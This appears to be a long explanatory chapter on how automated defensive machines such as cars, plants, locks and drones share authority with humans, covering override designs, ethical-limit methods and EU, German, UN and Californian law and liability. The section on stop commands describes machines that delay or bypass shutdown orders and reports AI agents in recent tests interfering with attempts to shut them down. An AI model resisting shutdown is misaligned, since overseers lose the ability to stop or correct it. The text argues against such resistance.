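Auto GCAS and MCAS both act first and let the pilot override them afterwards. A designer can also require approval before the machine acts, give a person a short time to veto the action, or allow no override. The choice depends on how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, and who will be hurt if the machine is wrong.

| Form of authority | Time available | If the action is a mistake | Who should be at risk |
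|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Minutes or longer | Hard to undo | May include outsiders who never agreed to the risk |
| Veto window | Long enough for someone on duty to look | Costly, but people can recover from it | Mostly the owner, or people who can get clear in time |
| Action followed by review | Less than a person needs | Quick to undo | Mostly the people it protects |
| No override | Too little to correct a wrong override | Does little harm | People who would suffer if someone else cancelled the defence |

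Approval and veto differ mainly in what happens if nobody answers, because the machine needs a reply to act under the first and to stop under the second. An attacker who cuts the phone line to a control room therefore defeats a defence that needs approval, but not one that allows a veto. If the attacker wants to provoke a needless shutdown, the veto is weaker, because nobody can veto the shutdown once the line is cut.

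A veto window is worth having if cancelling false alarms saves more than the delay adds in damage. At the plant where 9% of alarms are real and each needless shutdown costs $50,000, an operator who can cancel 60% of the false alarms within a minute saves an average of 0.91 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $27,300, per alarm. The delay does harm only when the attack is real, so the window is worthwhile as long as a minute's delay adds less than $27,300 / 0.09, or about $303,000, to the damage. If the operator also cancels one real alarm in ten, and each such mistake lets the full $1,000,000 of damage happen, the limit falls to about $226,000.

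The abort switch on a carbon dioxide system is a veto window of this kind, but it does badly on the third test, because using it can endanger the person at the switch.

Letting the machine act first and having people review the action afterwards suits Auto GCAS. It also suits RAIL, in which a human can take over at any time. The people who built and flew Auto GCAS preferred roughly this arrangement. Niedober and colleagues asked engineers and pilots to choose the highest level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. At level 7, the computer does the whole job and must tell the human what it did. At level 10, the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell the human, so it could repeat a mistake for months before anyone noticed. 80% of the engineers and 65% of the pilots chose level 7.

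Designers can reasonably rule out an override when cancelling an action would endanger someone other than the person cancelling it. For example, no guard can cancel the countdown on a delayed fire exit. This restriction should cover only a specific action in a specific situation, never the whole machine, so an engineer must still be able to take the door out of service.

Sometimes the tests conflict. A robotaxi with attackers at its windows has little time, but driving into them could permanently harm someone outside the car. No form of authority suits this case well. The car can sound its horn or back away along a clear path without asking anyone, which may give a person enough time to decide on anything more dangerous. The law may also require that a human be able to intervene, whatever the designer prefers.

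### A driver takes back a hacked car

Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, has worked through a case in which the human should clearly overrule the machine. In the scenario, summarised in *Protecting AI systems, preventing misuse* (Beyerer and Müller-Quade, 2022), terrorists attack a businesswoman's self-driving car through the radio link it uses to communicate with other cars and the roadside. In the worst case, they take control of the car and can steer it into a crowd.

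In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Best Case*, software notices that the car is behaving abnormally and warns the driver. In the meantime, rules that nobody can rewrite limit what the car may do to people. The driver switches off the autonomous mode, which puts the car into a safe state. She stops at a suitable place, and nobody is hurt.

It is sensible for the machine to act first, because it can act during the seconds when the driver can't. BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, describes a fictional driver who is daydreaming when she notices her car doing 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 60, and who needs a few seconds to switch to manual. At that speed, the car travels about 140 metres in five seconds. If the fixed rules had also capped the car's speed, she would have had longer to react.

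Whether the driver can take back control depends on the car's hardware as much as on the driver. If the switch for the autonomous mode only sends a request to the computer that the terrorists control, they can make the computer ignore the request. The switch has to disconnect that computer from the steering and brakes, and leave the driver a separate way to use them. The car also needs to have a driver, because a passenger in a Waymo can't take over, and the company's remote staff can only make suggestions to the software.

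The car also has to treat the person in the driving seat as entitled to take over, which she is in this scenario. But the person at the controls can be the threat, as in a stolen car or on the Germanwings flight.

### Who may use the override?

An override is a way into the machine, so an attacker will look for it. If anyone can use it, the attacker can switch off the defence first. But if it requires a password, a fingerprint and a working internet connection, it may shut out a paramedic trying to reach an unconscious driver.

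Engineers can ease this problem by making the proof of identity required depend on what the command does. Stopping a machine that can stop safely should require very little proof. Many factory machines have a large red button that anyone nearby can press, because a malicious press only interrupts production, while someone could lose an arm if there were no button. Restarting the machine, steering it or switching off its defences should require much more proof. A bystander could then stop a delivery robot that was dragging someone's coat, but couldn't send it into the road.

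This arrangement helps an attacker who wants the machine to stand still, as an outside stop button would have helped the men who attacked Watson's Waymo. So a robotaxi might stop immediately when told to by its passengers or the emergency services, but respond to a stranger outside only by moving slowly and alerting support. Officers who have had to block driverless cars with their own vehicles would probably say that the emergency services need a quick and reliable signal. A secret hand gesture would not work for long, because other people would learn it.

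Physical presence can serve as a credential. The F-16's paddle switch has no password because anyone who can reach it is already in the cockpit. A plant can likewise leave emergency accounts unlocked in a staffed control room. But presence gives poor protection against insiders, and it is a weak credential in a robotaxi, which carries strangers all day.

Remote commands need stronger proof of who sent them. The machine can check a digital signature, which shows that the sender holds a particular secret key, and require a new number in each message so that an attacker can't record an old command and replay it. These checks fail if someone steals the key, and a rescuer can't send a remote command at all if a flood or power cut takes down the network. A machine that people may have to stop in a disaster should therefore have a local control that works without any network, such as a switch behind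 a cover that breaks and sets off an alarm. The broken cover leaves a record, so honest people can use the switch in a hurry and explain why later.

In the remaining cases, the machine can do less than it is asked. If a remote command to disable a car's defences has a valid signature but comes from an unfamiliar place, the car could pull over and wait for a second person to confirm the command. A delay suits commands to weaken the defences better than commands to stop or move away, because a firefighter may need the car off a hose immediately.

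### Why a stop command must never count as a threat

A legitimate shutdown can look like an attack to the machine, because both interrupt the service, cut connections and end processes that the machine is supposed to protect. If a designer tells a system only to minimise lost service, obeying its owner's order to stop would lose a lot of service for no obvious benefit, so the system may delay or bypass the order.

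People need the stop command most when the machine's assessment is wrong. Suppose an attacker has altered a reactor controller's stored policies so that it classes the intruder's commands as normal. An engineer notices and orders it to stop. If the controller uses the altered policies to decide whether stopping is justified, it will conclude that the engineer is the threat. The more confident it is in that conclusion, the harder it will resist. A faulty sensor can also make a machine resist its operators without any attacker, as happened on the 737 MAX. In some recent tests, AI agents working on a task have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

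The machine may check whether a stop command is genuine, but not whether it is wise. Forged stop commands are a real danger, and they should be dealt with in the channel that carries the command. A forgery that gets through usually causes an outage, but if the machine can refuse genuine commands, people may be unable to end an accident that it is causing.

A machine can obey a stop command by following a safe stopping sequence that engineers defined beforehand, such as landing a drone on the nearest clear ground. Cutting the power at once would drop the drone out of the sky or leave a reactor without cooling. The drone's software may choose among the clear places to land, but it must land within a time limit. If it hasn't finished by then, a separate and much simpler device that the main software can't reprogram should take over. On a drone, that device might cut the motors and open a parachute.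 In a plant, it is the safety instrumented system, which is one more reason to keep that system off the controller's network.

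## Can ethical limits be built into the machine?

Even a machine that always obeys a stop command makes most of its decisions when nobody is giving it orders. For an ethical limit to hold at those times, an engineer has to turn it into something software can check. Researchers have proposed fixing the limits in advance, simulating the consequences of each option, letting users choose, and having the machine negotiate with the people it affects.

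### Fixed limits and ranked priorities

Suppose a museum's security system detects an intruder one evening while a few staff and cleaners are still inside. It can lock every door, lock only the galleries, or leave the doors alone and call a guard. Locking every door will probably catch the intruder, but it also traps everyone else if a fire starts. The table gives invented figures for each response. Its last column adds the two kinds of loss, counting each death as $10 million.

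| Response | Chance that someone dies | Expected loss from theft | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock every door | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Lock the galleries | 1 in 50,000 | $8,000 | $8,200 |
| Call a guard | 1 in 100,000 | $30,000 | $30,100 |

A system that uses the weighted sum picks the lowest total and locks every door. A system that ranks life above property compares the chances of death first and considers theft only to break a tie, so it calls a guard. If the designer instead sets a fixed limit, ruling out any response with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing someone, and the system picks the lowest total from the remaining responses, it locks the galleries.

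As with the car software REACT, the weighted sum depends on choosing the right weights, and here the system would lock every door unless a life were valued at more than $75 million. The ranking has the opposite fault. It accepts $22,000 in extra thefts to avoid an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and it would accept $22 million for the same reduction in risk. Two responses almost never carry exactly the same risk to life, so the system would rarely consider property. It would also rely on tiny differences between estimates that are little better than guesses.

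Engineers can avoid some of this guesswork by limiting the machine's actions instead of their possible results. A rule such as "Never hold a door shut against someone who is trying to leave" requires no estimate of the chance of fire, and an engineer can test it by pushing on the door. The rule forbids locking every door, whatever value the designer assigns to a life.

Menon and Alexander (2018) point out in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that rules are conceptually simpler to program than a calculation of harm, but that the designer has to find a rule for every situation the machine may meet. Rules can also conflict. Suppose the museum adds a second rule, that nobody may enter a room full of extinguishing gas. If someone's only way out of a burning gallery is through such a room, the first rule requires the door to open and the second requires it to stay shut.

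### A controller that simulates the consequences

A rule may also leave more undecided than its author realised. *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems* (Trentesaux and Karnouskos, 2021) gives the example of a rule that a train must make an emergency stop if it catches fire. A human driver knows not to stop in the middle of a tunnel or on a high bridge, but a driverless train needs some other way to choose where to stop.

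They propose an "ethical controller" that combines rules with predictions. It classifies each event together with the machine's current state, and then does one of three things:

- in a normal situation, it applies ordinary safety limits, such as a cap on speed;
- in a familiar situation that raises an ethical risk, it follows rules that engineers wrote beforehand, and if these leave several options or none, it simulates the options and takes the one with the best outcome;
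- in an unfamiliar situation, it has no rules to follow, so it simulates a short list of default responses and picks the best.

The simulations run on a digital twin, a software model of the machine and its surroundings that starts from current sensor readings. The controller records any decision it reaches this way before acting on it. Engineers can later review the record and turn the decision into a rule for the whole fleet, so that the controller has to rely on simulation less often.

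Trentesaux and Karnouskos tried the idea in two simulated emergencies. In the first, a train with 90 passengers catches fire in a tunnel, and the rules allow three stopping places. In the second, two fires break out at once in a factory with 37 workers, but the factory's designers had planned for only one fire.

| Fire | Response | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop at once | 63 of 90 |
| Train | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 of 90 |
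| Train | Stop 300 metres past the tunnel | 83 of 90 |
| Factory | Sound the alarm and open all doors | 28 of 37 |
| Factory | Sound the alarm and send everyone to the west exit | 32 of 37 |
| Factory | Sound the alarm and send everyone to the north exit | 21 of 37 |
| Factory | Sound the alarm and send everyone to the east exit | 12 of 37 |

The controller chose the end of the tunnel and the west exit, which saved 21 more passengers and four more workers than the standard responses. But bad advice can do harm. In the factory, sending everyone east saves 16 fewer people than a plain alarm with no directions. If the controller's mistakes were always to send people east when they should go west, it would have to be right more than 80% of the time to do better than the alarm. Trentesaux and Karnouskos accept that a faulty sensor could lead the controller to make things worse.

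The experiment shows that the controller can pick the best option within a simple model, but not that the model is right. The simulated workers all follow the advice, and they die only when the temperature around them passes a threshold, so the model leaves out deaths from smoke. Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn readers not to take the numbers literally. A real controller would also have to finish its simulations while the fire was spreading and track where every worker was, which would intrude on their privacy.

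Both fires are also morally easy cases, because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. The researchers admit that a good outcome is much harder to define when people disagree about what matters or how far ahead to look. More worryingly, the rules stop applying in unfamiliar situations, where the simulation is least reliable. Engineers could correct this by keeping a few absolute prohibitions in force at all times, even when the controller can't classify what is happening.

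### Settings that the user chooses

Someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020) argue in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* that users should make much of that decision. An ethics setting is a standing command that the machine's software must take into account, such as "protect the passengers". The manufacturer can fix the same setting for everyone, or users can choose their own and change it before each trip. Many settings would concern small matters, such as whether a car slows down to let another join a busy road.

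Their first argument is about resilience. No design prevents every failure, so people have to decide beforehand what to protect when one happens, much as a country facing bushfires has to decide whether houses, wildlife or power plants come first. If users make that choice, even a crash preserves one important value, people's control over decisions that affect their own lives.

The other argument concerns the "responsibility gap", which occurs when people could have prevented a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues imagine a society where lightning is so rare that the law reasonably doesn't require lightning rods. If lightning kills people in a building, a rod would have saved them, but neither the builder nor the lawmakers did anything wrong. Driverless cars could cause similar deaths if nobody required manufacturers to think about moral choices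 and users had no influence over them. With ethics settings, manufacturers become responsible for offering the choice and users for what they choose.

In *Here's a terrible idea*, Patrick Lin (2014) is unconvinced by letting customers choose a car's ethical settings. One customer could set the car to value his life above everyone else's, and the setting merely passes responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer. Many customers might well choose such a setting, since research cited by Menon and Alexander in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* found that potential buyers prefer a car that puts its passengers before other people.

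Suppose a self-protective setting saves one passenger a year for every million cars but kills three people outside them. Each owner is safer choosing it, but if all owners do, two more people die each year for every million cars. Pedestrians who don't own a car bear the extra risk without any of the benefit.

Soltanzadeh and colleagues agree that regulators should limit which settings users can choose. They would ban settings that discriminate by race or gender, because the duty to protect others from harm outweighs the user's freedom. The German Ethics Commission's rules would also exclude a setting that sacrifices pedestrians to save passengers.

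Soltanzadeh and colleagues' argument from autonomy is convincing only for risks that users take on themselves. A robotaxi passenger could reasonably set the car to call the police as soon as someone hits a window, but not to push past whoever is standing in front. Users could also be free to make a machine gentler than the law requires. Soltanzadeh and colleagues suggest this for autonomous weapons, which a commander could set to use less harmful means where the law would allow a lethal attack. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test any settings on users.

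### Preferences negotiated while the machine runs

A robotaxi passenger may ride alone, but a museum's staff, cleaners and visitors share its doors and may want different things from them. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (February 2026), Autili, Memon and colleagues propose that a system should work out such differences while it is running. They criticise designers for settling ethical priorities in advance, because people may disagree with those priorities, the right trade-off can change with the circumstances, and several answers may be defensible.

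They distinguish hard from soft constraints as the philosopher Luciano Floridi does. Law, regulation and safety set the hard constraints, and whatever they leave open is soft. For a drone that monitors the environment, aviation safety rules and airspace regulations are hard constraints. Soft constraints cover how closely the drone may film near houses, or how much it may disturb wildlife to collect better data. These limits may differ between a village and a nature reserve, or from one season to the next.

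The drone would treat people's preferences as requirements and keep them up to date with the same loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution that it uses for everything else. If it began flying more often, for example, it would have to detect that better data now conflicted with residents' privacy, look for a compromise within the hard limits and record the reason for its choice. Its designers would write the procedure for collecting preferences, detecting conflicts and enforcing the limits, but not the compromise itself. Autili and colleagues also don't want the drone to convert privacy, wildlife and data into a single score, because that would bring back the problems of the weighted sum.

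Defensive actions leave little time for negotiation. If someone throws stones at the drone, filming him may provide evidence but will also record the gardens behind him. The drone can't consult the residents during the attack, but they could have agreed beforehand on how long its operator may keep such footage. Negotiation therefore suits soft choices that people can settle before an attack.

So far this is only a proposal. Autili and colleagues say they offer no concrete solution, and they leave building, simulating and user-testing the negotiation system to future work. They don't yet know how to ensure that negotiations reach an agreement, or how to represent people who are affected but don't take part. They also ask how a system can learn from feedback without being manipulated. This matters especially for a machine that people attack, since a stone-thrower who could pose as a hundred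 residents might get the drone to stop filming.

### An argument about who bears which risk

Whichever method a designer uses, the people at risk may never learn what ethical choices it contains. Menon and Alexander want designers to set out those choices in an ethics assurance case, where regulators can challenge them. Safety engineers already write assurance cases, which consist of claims about a system, evidence for each claim, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient.

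The ethics version concentrates on risk transfer, where a new system may reduce the total risk while moving some of it onto different people. Menon and Alexander (2018) give the example of compulsory vaccination, which lowers deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people. They argue that developers must explicitly justify such a transfer, even when the total risk falls.

The same total risk can be divided between groups in different ways, so knowing the total alone isn't enough. Suppose two groups face yearly risks of death of 10 and 4 in a million, and engineers can cut these risks by a combined 6 in a million. If they reduce both risks by the same amount, the groups end up with 7 and 1, which Menon and Alexander call fairness in improvement. If they aim for equal risks, each group ends up with 4, which Menon and Alexander call fairness in outcome. They ask developers to say which approach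 they followed and why.

They wrote the detailed version for self-driving cars but expect it to work for other autonomous systems. For the museum's plan to lock every door, the argument might begin with a list of who gains, who loses and who knows about it.

| Who | What the lock changes for them | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| The museum | Loses less to theft | Chose the lock |
| Security guards | Are less likely to have to chase an intruder | Have had training on the lock |
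| Cleaners | May be unable to escape from a fire or from the intruder | May work for another company and never have heard of the lock |
| Firefighters | May lose time getting in | Know only if the museum has told them |

The museum would then have to support five claims, adapted here from Menon and Alexander's template:

- **The engineers acted professionally.** Audit records show, for instance, that they reported failed tests.
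- **The ethical requirement is clear and suits the building.** The museum might decide that the lock may keep people out but never in, and check this against the fire code and what people in the building would expect.
- **The design follows from the requirement.** The engineers state which risks they traded against each other, and specify an inside handle that works whatever the software does.
- **The lock meets the requirement.** Someone tries every door from the inside with the power off, with the controller crashed and during an intruder alarm.
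- **The museum keeps checking.** If it starts holding evening concerts, many more people will be behind those doors, and it has to review the argument.

Locking every door is a bad plan because it traps people inside, and the museum can't justify it by the thefts it would prevent. British law requires organisations to reduce safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and Menon and Alexander argue in a 2018 paper that a security benefit can't justify a higher safety risk under that principle. Fewer injuries to guards would be a safety benefit, but the museum would still have to justify putting cleaners in more danger to protect guards. A better design would disable only the outside handles. A thief could then walk out with a painting, so the museum would bear most of the remaining risk, which seems right because it owns the paintings and chose the lock.

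Menon and Alexander also want developers to tell the people affected about the risk, since people can't consent to a risk they don't know about. They concede that pedestrians have never explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either. Telling people may not be enough, because a cleaner who would lose her job by objecting has hardly consented freely.

The template includes no standard for which transfers are acceptable, so a museum could use it to document a decision to endanger its cleaners. Documenting the decision helps only if someone outside the museum reads the argument and has the power to reject it. Menon and Alexander had not yet applied their method to a working case study, so its practical value remains unproven.

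### Telling people what the machine may decide

Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar (2017), in *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems*, use an assurance case to document the ethically difficult decisions a system may make or enable, and what its provider has done to make users aware of them. Users then judge for themselves whether those decisions are acceptable.

The researchers begin with decisions that a safety or security analysis has already linked to some danger. They then rate each one from 0 to 6 for ethical sensitivity. Their rating table amounts to a simple sum:

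sensitivity = how little the user knows + how little influence the user has

The first number is 0 if the user knows that the decision may be made, what triggers it and what follows, and rises to 4 if the user doesn't know about it at all. The second is 0 if the user makes the decision, 1 if the system does and 2 if an outside party does. For a cleaner who has never heard that the museum's doors can lock themselves, the decision scores 4 + 1 = 5. Proper training could reduce this to 1. If an outside security company can also lock the doors, its decisions score 6 for an uninformed cleaner and can't fall below 2.

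Šljivo and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that can hold its driver to the speed limit, even when she is rushing a patient to hospital. The car's decision scores 5 if she doesn't know about this function. They suggest telling drivers about it through the manual, the seller and a dashboard sticker. An outside company's decision to process her location data without her knowledge scores 6. The scale doesn't measure harm, so it rates a loss of privacy as more sensitive than a delay that could kill the patient. The method is untested. The researchers did not check whether stickers or manuals make drivers more aware. One of their diagrams also gives the speed decision a score of 2 instead of 5.

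People need these warnings before anything goes wrong, and a log helps them find out afterwards what the machine did. Trentesaux and Karnouskos's controller saves the context of each simulated decision, and Autili and colleagues want records of the preferences and constraints behind each compromise. For the museum's doors, a useful log would include the detector's readings, the responses the system rejected and the time each door locked and opened. The museum would also need to store the log where neither an intruder nor its own managers could alter it.

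## Who sets the limits, and who is liable when the defence does harm?

A log of when the museum's doors locked doesn't show who had the right to decide that they should. Usually several people have each decided part of it. The designer chooses which responses the machine has, and the owner often adjusts how readily it uses them. An operator on duty, or support staff in another city, may be able to cancel an action once it has begun. Regulators rule out some designs beforehand. Police and firefighters give orders at the scene, but the people exposed to the danger usually have no part in any of these decisions.

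| System | Who sets the threshold for acting | Who can override it | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | The company that writes the driving software | Remote staff, as far as the software accepts their suggestions; police, mostly through the company | Passengers, pedestrians, people waiting for a blocked ambulance |
| Building with automatic locks | The installer and the owner, within the fire code | Anyone who can reach a release; a guard; the fire brigade | Occupants, cleaners, firefighters |
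| Chemical plant | Process engineers for safety shutdowns; the security team for network defences | Control-room operators, sometimes only with a supervisor's approval | Workers, neighbours, customers |

One company makes nearly all the decisions about the taxi, so an injured person knows whom to ask. In a building, the lock maker, alarm installer, landlord and guards may come from four different firms, and each can assume that another has checked what the doors do in a false alarm.

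### Emergency stops and machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers factory robots, powered gates and most other equipment with moving parts. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that lawmakers corrected that date from 14 January.

The regulation is clearest about emergency stops. Most machines must have one that works at all times. The selected operating mode overrides every other control except the emergency stop. Once someone gives the stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and releasing the button must not restart it. A machine must therefore stop when someone presses the button, even if it is defending itself.

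The manufacturer has to work out what a safe stop is. The emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. For a crane with a load above people's heads, this probably means holding the load still with the brakes. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if having one would not make it safer.

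Manufacturers must also design the control system to withstand malicious attacks they could reasonably foresee. Connecting another device or losing the network must not create a hazard. But the regulation does not require a machine to detect an attack and respond to it, so a machine that only withstands the attack can comply.

Stricter rules apply to "self-evolving" machines, whose software changes its own behaviour as it learns. They must stay within the task and space the manufacturer defined, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of every machine's safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change a setting if that could create a hazard. For example, a robot that learns its collision sensor often gives false alarms must not make the sensor less sensitive if someone could get hurt.

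Finner and colleagues wanted owners to set the thresholds at which a system defends itself, but the Machinery Regulation lets them do so only where the change is harmless. The manufacturer can't always decide alone either, since an independent body must assess safety components that keep learning, according to the European Parliament's summary.

### The duty to let a human oversee AI

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to let people overrule a machine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their decisions, and stop them in a safe state.

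Companies have to provide these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". The maker of a system like the F-16's automatic rescue could argue that waiting for a human would defeat its purpose. The powers also belong to the people chosen to oversee the system by the organisation using it. That might mean a stop button for a security manager, but this article doesn't give the cleaner behind the locked door a right to one.

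Nobody can rely on Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a product covered by EU safety law. A model on sale before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but if public authorities use it, it must comply by August 2030. A private landlord could therefore run an exempt system for many years.

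The 2026 regulation also exempted machinery from the direct application of Article 14. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) calls that regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Cars were already exempt because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to robotaxis or factory robots, and will matter more for AI that keeps water, gas, heating and electricity supplies safe.

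Even there, it may be hard to tell which defences the high-risk rules cover. An explanatory passage in the AI Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure. On that reading, a program that can shut down a waterworks when it detects signs of an intruder might fall outside the rules. But the 2026 amendments count any AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a false alarm that cuts off a town's water could do that. The wider reading is better because the danger depends on what the program can switch off.

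Article 14 is much stricter about defences that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A shopping centre could not let its doors lock automatically because a camera had matched a visitor to a list of known thieves. The rule has exceptions for police and border control, but no exception for cases that need a fast response.

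### Connected products and their essential functions

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network, such as door controllers and industrial sensors. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Act's design requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Under the 2026 amendments, a product that meets them will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

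The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to protect the availability of a product's "essential and basic functions", even after an attack. This resembles the principle in IEC 62443, but the Act does not define the term. A lock maker could decide that the essential function of its door is to keep strangers out, while a tenant trapped inside would need it to open.

Products must also do as little harm as possible to the services of other devices and networks. A controller that defended itself by flooding its neighbours with traffic would probably break this rule, as the Welchia worm would have done. Users must be able to reset a product to its original state. This should make lock-outs like the one in the German office building rarer, although it won't help owners of equipment already installed.

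### Rules for cars

The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act both exclude ordinary cars, so what a car under attack may do is a matter for vehicle law.

UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's whole life, build in measures that detect and prevent attacks, and be able to analyse an attack afterwards. But it doesn't prescribe what the car should do when it detects an attack, so a manufacturer could install a system such as REACT and justify almost any of its 33 responses. The United States is not part of this UN scheme.

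UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver remains available. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. The slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed 25.7 seconds to take over. The driver can override the system by steering, but the regulation allows the system to weaken or ignore a steering input if it calculates that the input would cause an imminent collision. In January 2026, a working group approved a draft of a broader UN regulation for vehicles with no driver. It relies heavily on a safety case that the manufacturer writes.

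Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act is more specific. It applies to driverless vehicles, which must have a "technical supervisor", a person who monitors them remotely. It divides authority as follows:

- The supervisor and the passengers can switch off the automated driving at any time, and the car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition.
- If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve.
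- If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone inside or outside traffic, the car must refuse and go to a minimal risk condition.
- If the radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the car must also go to a minimal risk condition.

Germany's rule on breaking traffic laws is stricter than Waymo's practice in America, where the software decides when to cross a double yellow line. In Germany a human would have to approve the crossing. Requiring approval slows the car down and could overwhelm the supervisors if a hundred cars met the same blocked street, but it makes a named person responsible for the decision.

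In Sherman Watson's case, the rule on dangerous orders would have required the car to refuse if a supervisor told it to drive forward while a man held its bumper. The car could still have reversed along a clear road. The rule also protects bystanders if an attacker impersonates the supervisor, because the car has to check the manoeuvre whoever ordered it.

The rule on radio links legally requires the car to protect itself, but anyone who can jam the link can exploit the rule to make the car stop. Legislators presumably judged that a stationary car is safer than one under a stranger's control. This is usually true, but not if the car stops on a railway crossing.

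California has concentrated on what emergency services may order. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, an official can send a robotaxi company an electronic boundary around an emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers a mile in two minutes, so the rule is better at keeping cars away from a fire than at stopping one that is about to drive over a hose. For the second case, the law requires a voice link in the car through which a firefighter can speak to a remote worker. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law with no driver to ticket.

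### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

These laws mostly let people stop a machine. A worker can stop a factory robot, a German passenger can stop a driverless car, and a Californian fire chief can clear a street. None of these laws gives a passenger the right to make the car leave, which is what Watson asked support to do.

They also give little guidance on what happens when two authorised people disagree. Suppose a supervisor in Germany has approved reversing away from attackers, and a panicking passenger presses the button to end automated driving. The car must then seek a minimal risk condition, which may put it back among the attackers. A manufacturer could reasonably treat getting away from them as part of reaching that condition, but the statute doesn't specify this.

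The largest gap is that no rule described here states how probable an attack must be before a machine may lock a door, cut a network link or shut down a production line. The Machinery Regulation forbids hazardous settings, and the fire codes set a few fixed triggers. Otherwise, the manufacturer chooses the threshold, and usually only an investigator or a court asks it to explain that choice.

### Who pays for a wrong defence?

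In the EU, an injured person can now claim under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

A manufacturer is liable when a defect in its product causes damage, even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product. The damage can be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data.

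Liability covers both a machine that acts when it shouldn't and one that fails to act when it should. Under the directive, if a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective. Not every failure is a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect an alarm to catch everything. The directive has no equivalent provision for protective products that cause damage by acting needlessly, although its general test for defects covers them. If courts give much weight to this difference, manufacturers will have a reason to make their machines act too readily.

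If a product is defective because its manufacturer left a flaw open, and a criminal uses that flaw to hurt someone, the criminal's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can also be liable for harm caused by a missing security update, if it was still able to supply one. This matters for buildings, where controllers often stay in use after the manufacturer has lost interest in them.

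The directive does not cover some people whose decisions lead to harm, such as an owner who set a reckless threshold or a guard who ignored a trapped visitor. They are liable only under national law, which usually requires some fault, though Germany makes a vehicle's registered keeper liable for injuries without proof of fault, even if the car was driving itself. An owner whose device injures people exactly as he intended, as the Brineys' did, can't blame a defect.

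### A false alarm in a paint shop

Suppose a furniture factory in the EU buys a spray booth in the spring of 2027. Its fans draw solvent fumes away from the painter. The manufacturer has included security software that shuts the booth down when it detects an intruder. A technician connects a laptop to update the fan controller. The software wrongly classifies this as an attack and stops everything, including the fans. The painter breathes the fumes, faints and fractures her skull.

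To win compensation from the manufacturer, she must prove that the booth was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. The false alarm alone may not be enough, because every detector produces some. The booth's response to the alarm is a better argument, because the Machinery Regulation says that connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and here it did. When a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the product is defective. It also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect, as fainting is when the fans stop. The manufacturer can try to rebut both presumptions.

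The manufacturer might reply that the factory had lowered the software's threshold from 95% confidence to 80%. This could backfire, since it should have prevented operators from choosing a setting that could create a hazard. It might blame the firm that wrote the software, but the painter can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this is hard to believe because the fault appears when someone plugs in a laptop.

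If the painter had ignored an instruction to wear a mask, the court could reduce her compensation. Even if the laptop had been carrying real malware, stopping the fans would have been the wrong response, because the booth could have cut off the paint and kept the fans running.

Her employer may be at fault for allowing the update while she was spraying, though in many countries workplace insurance handles such claims. The factory can't use the directive to recover its lost production, because only natural persons can claim under it.

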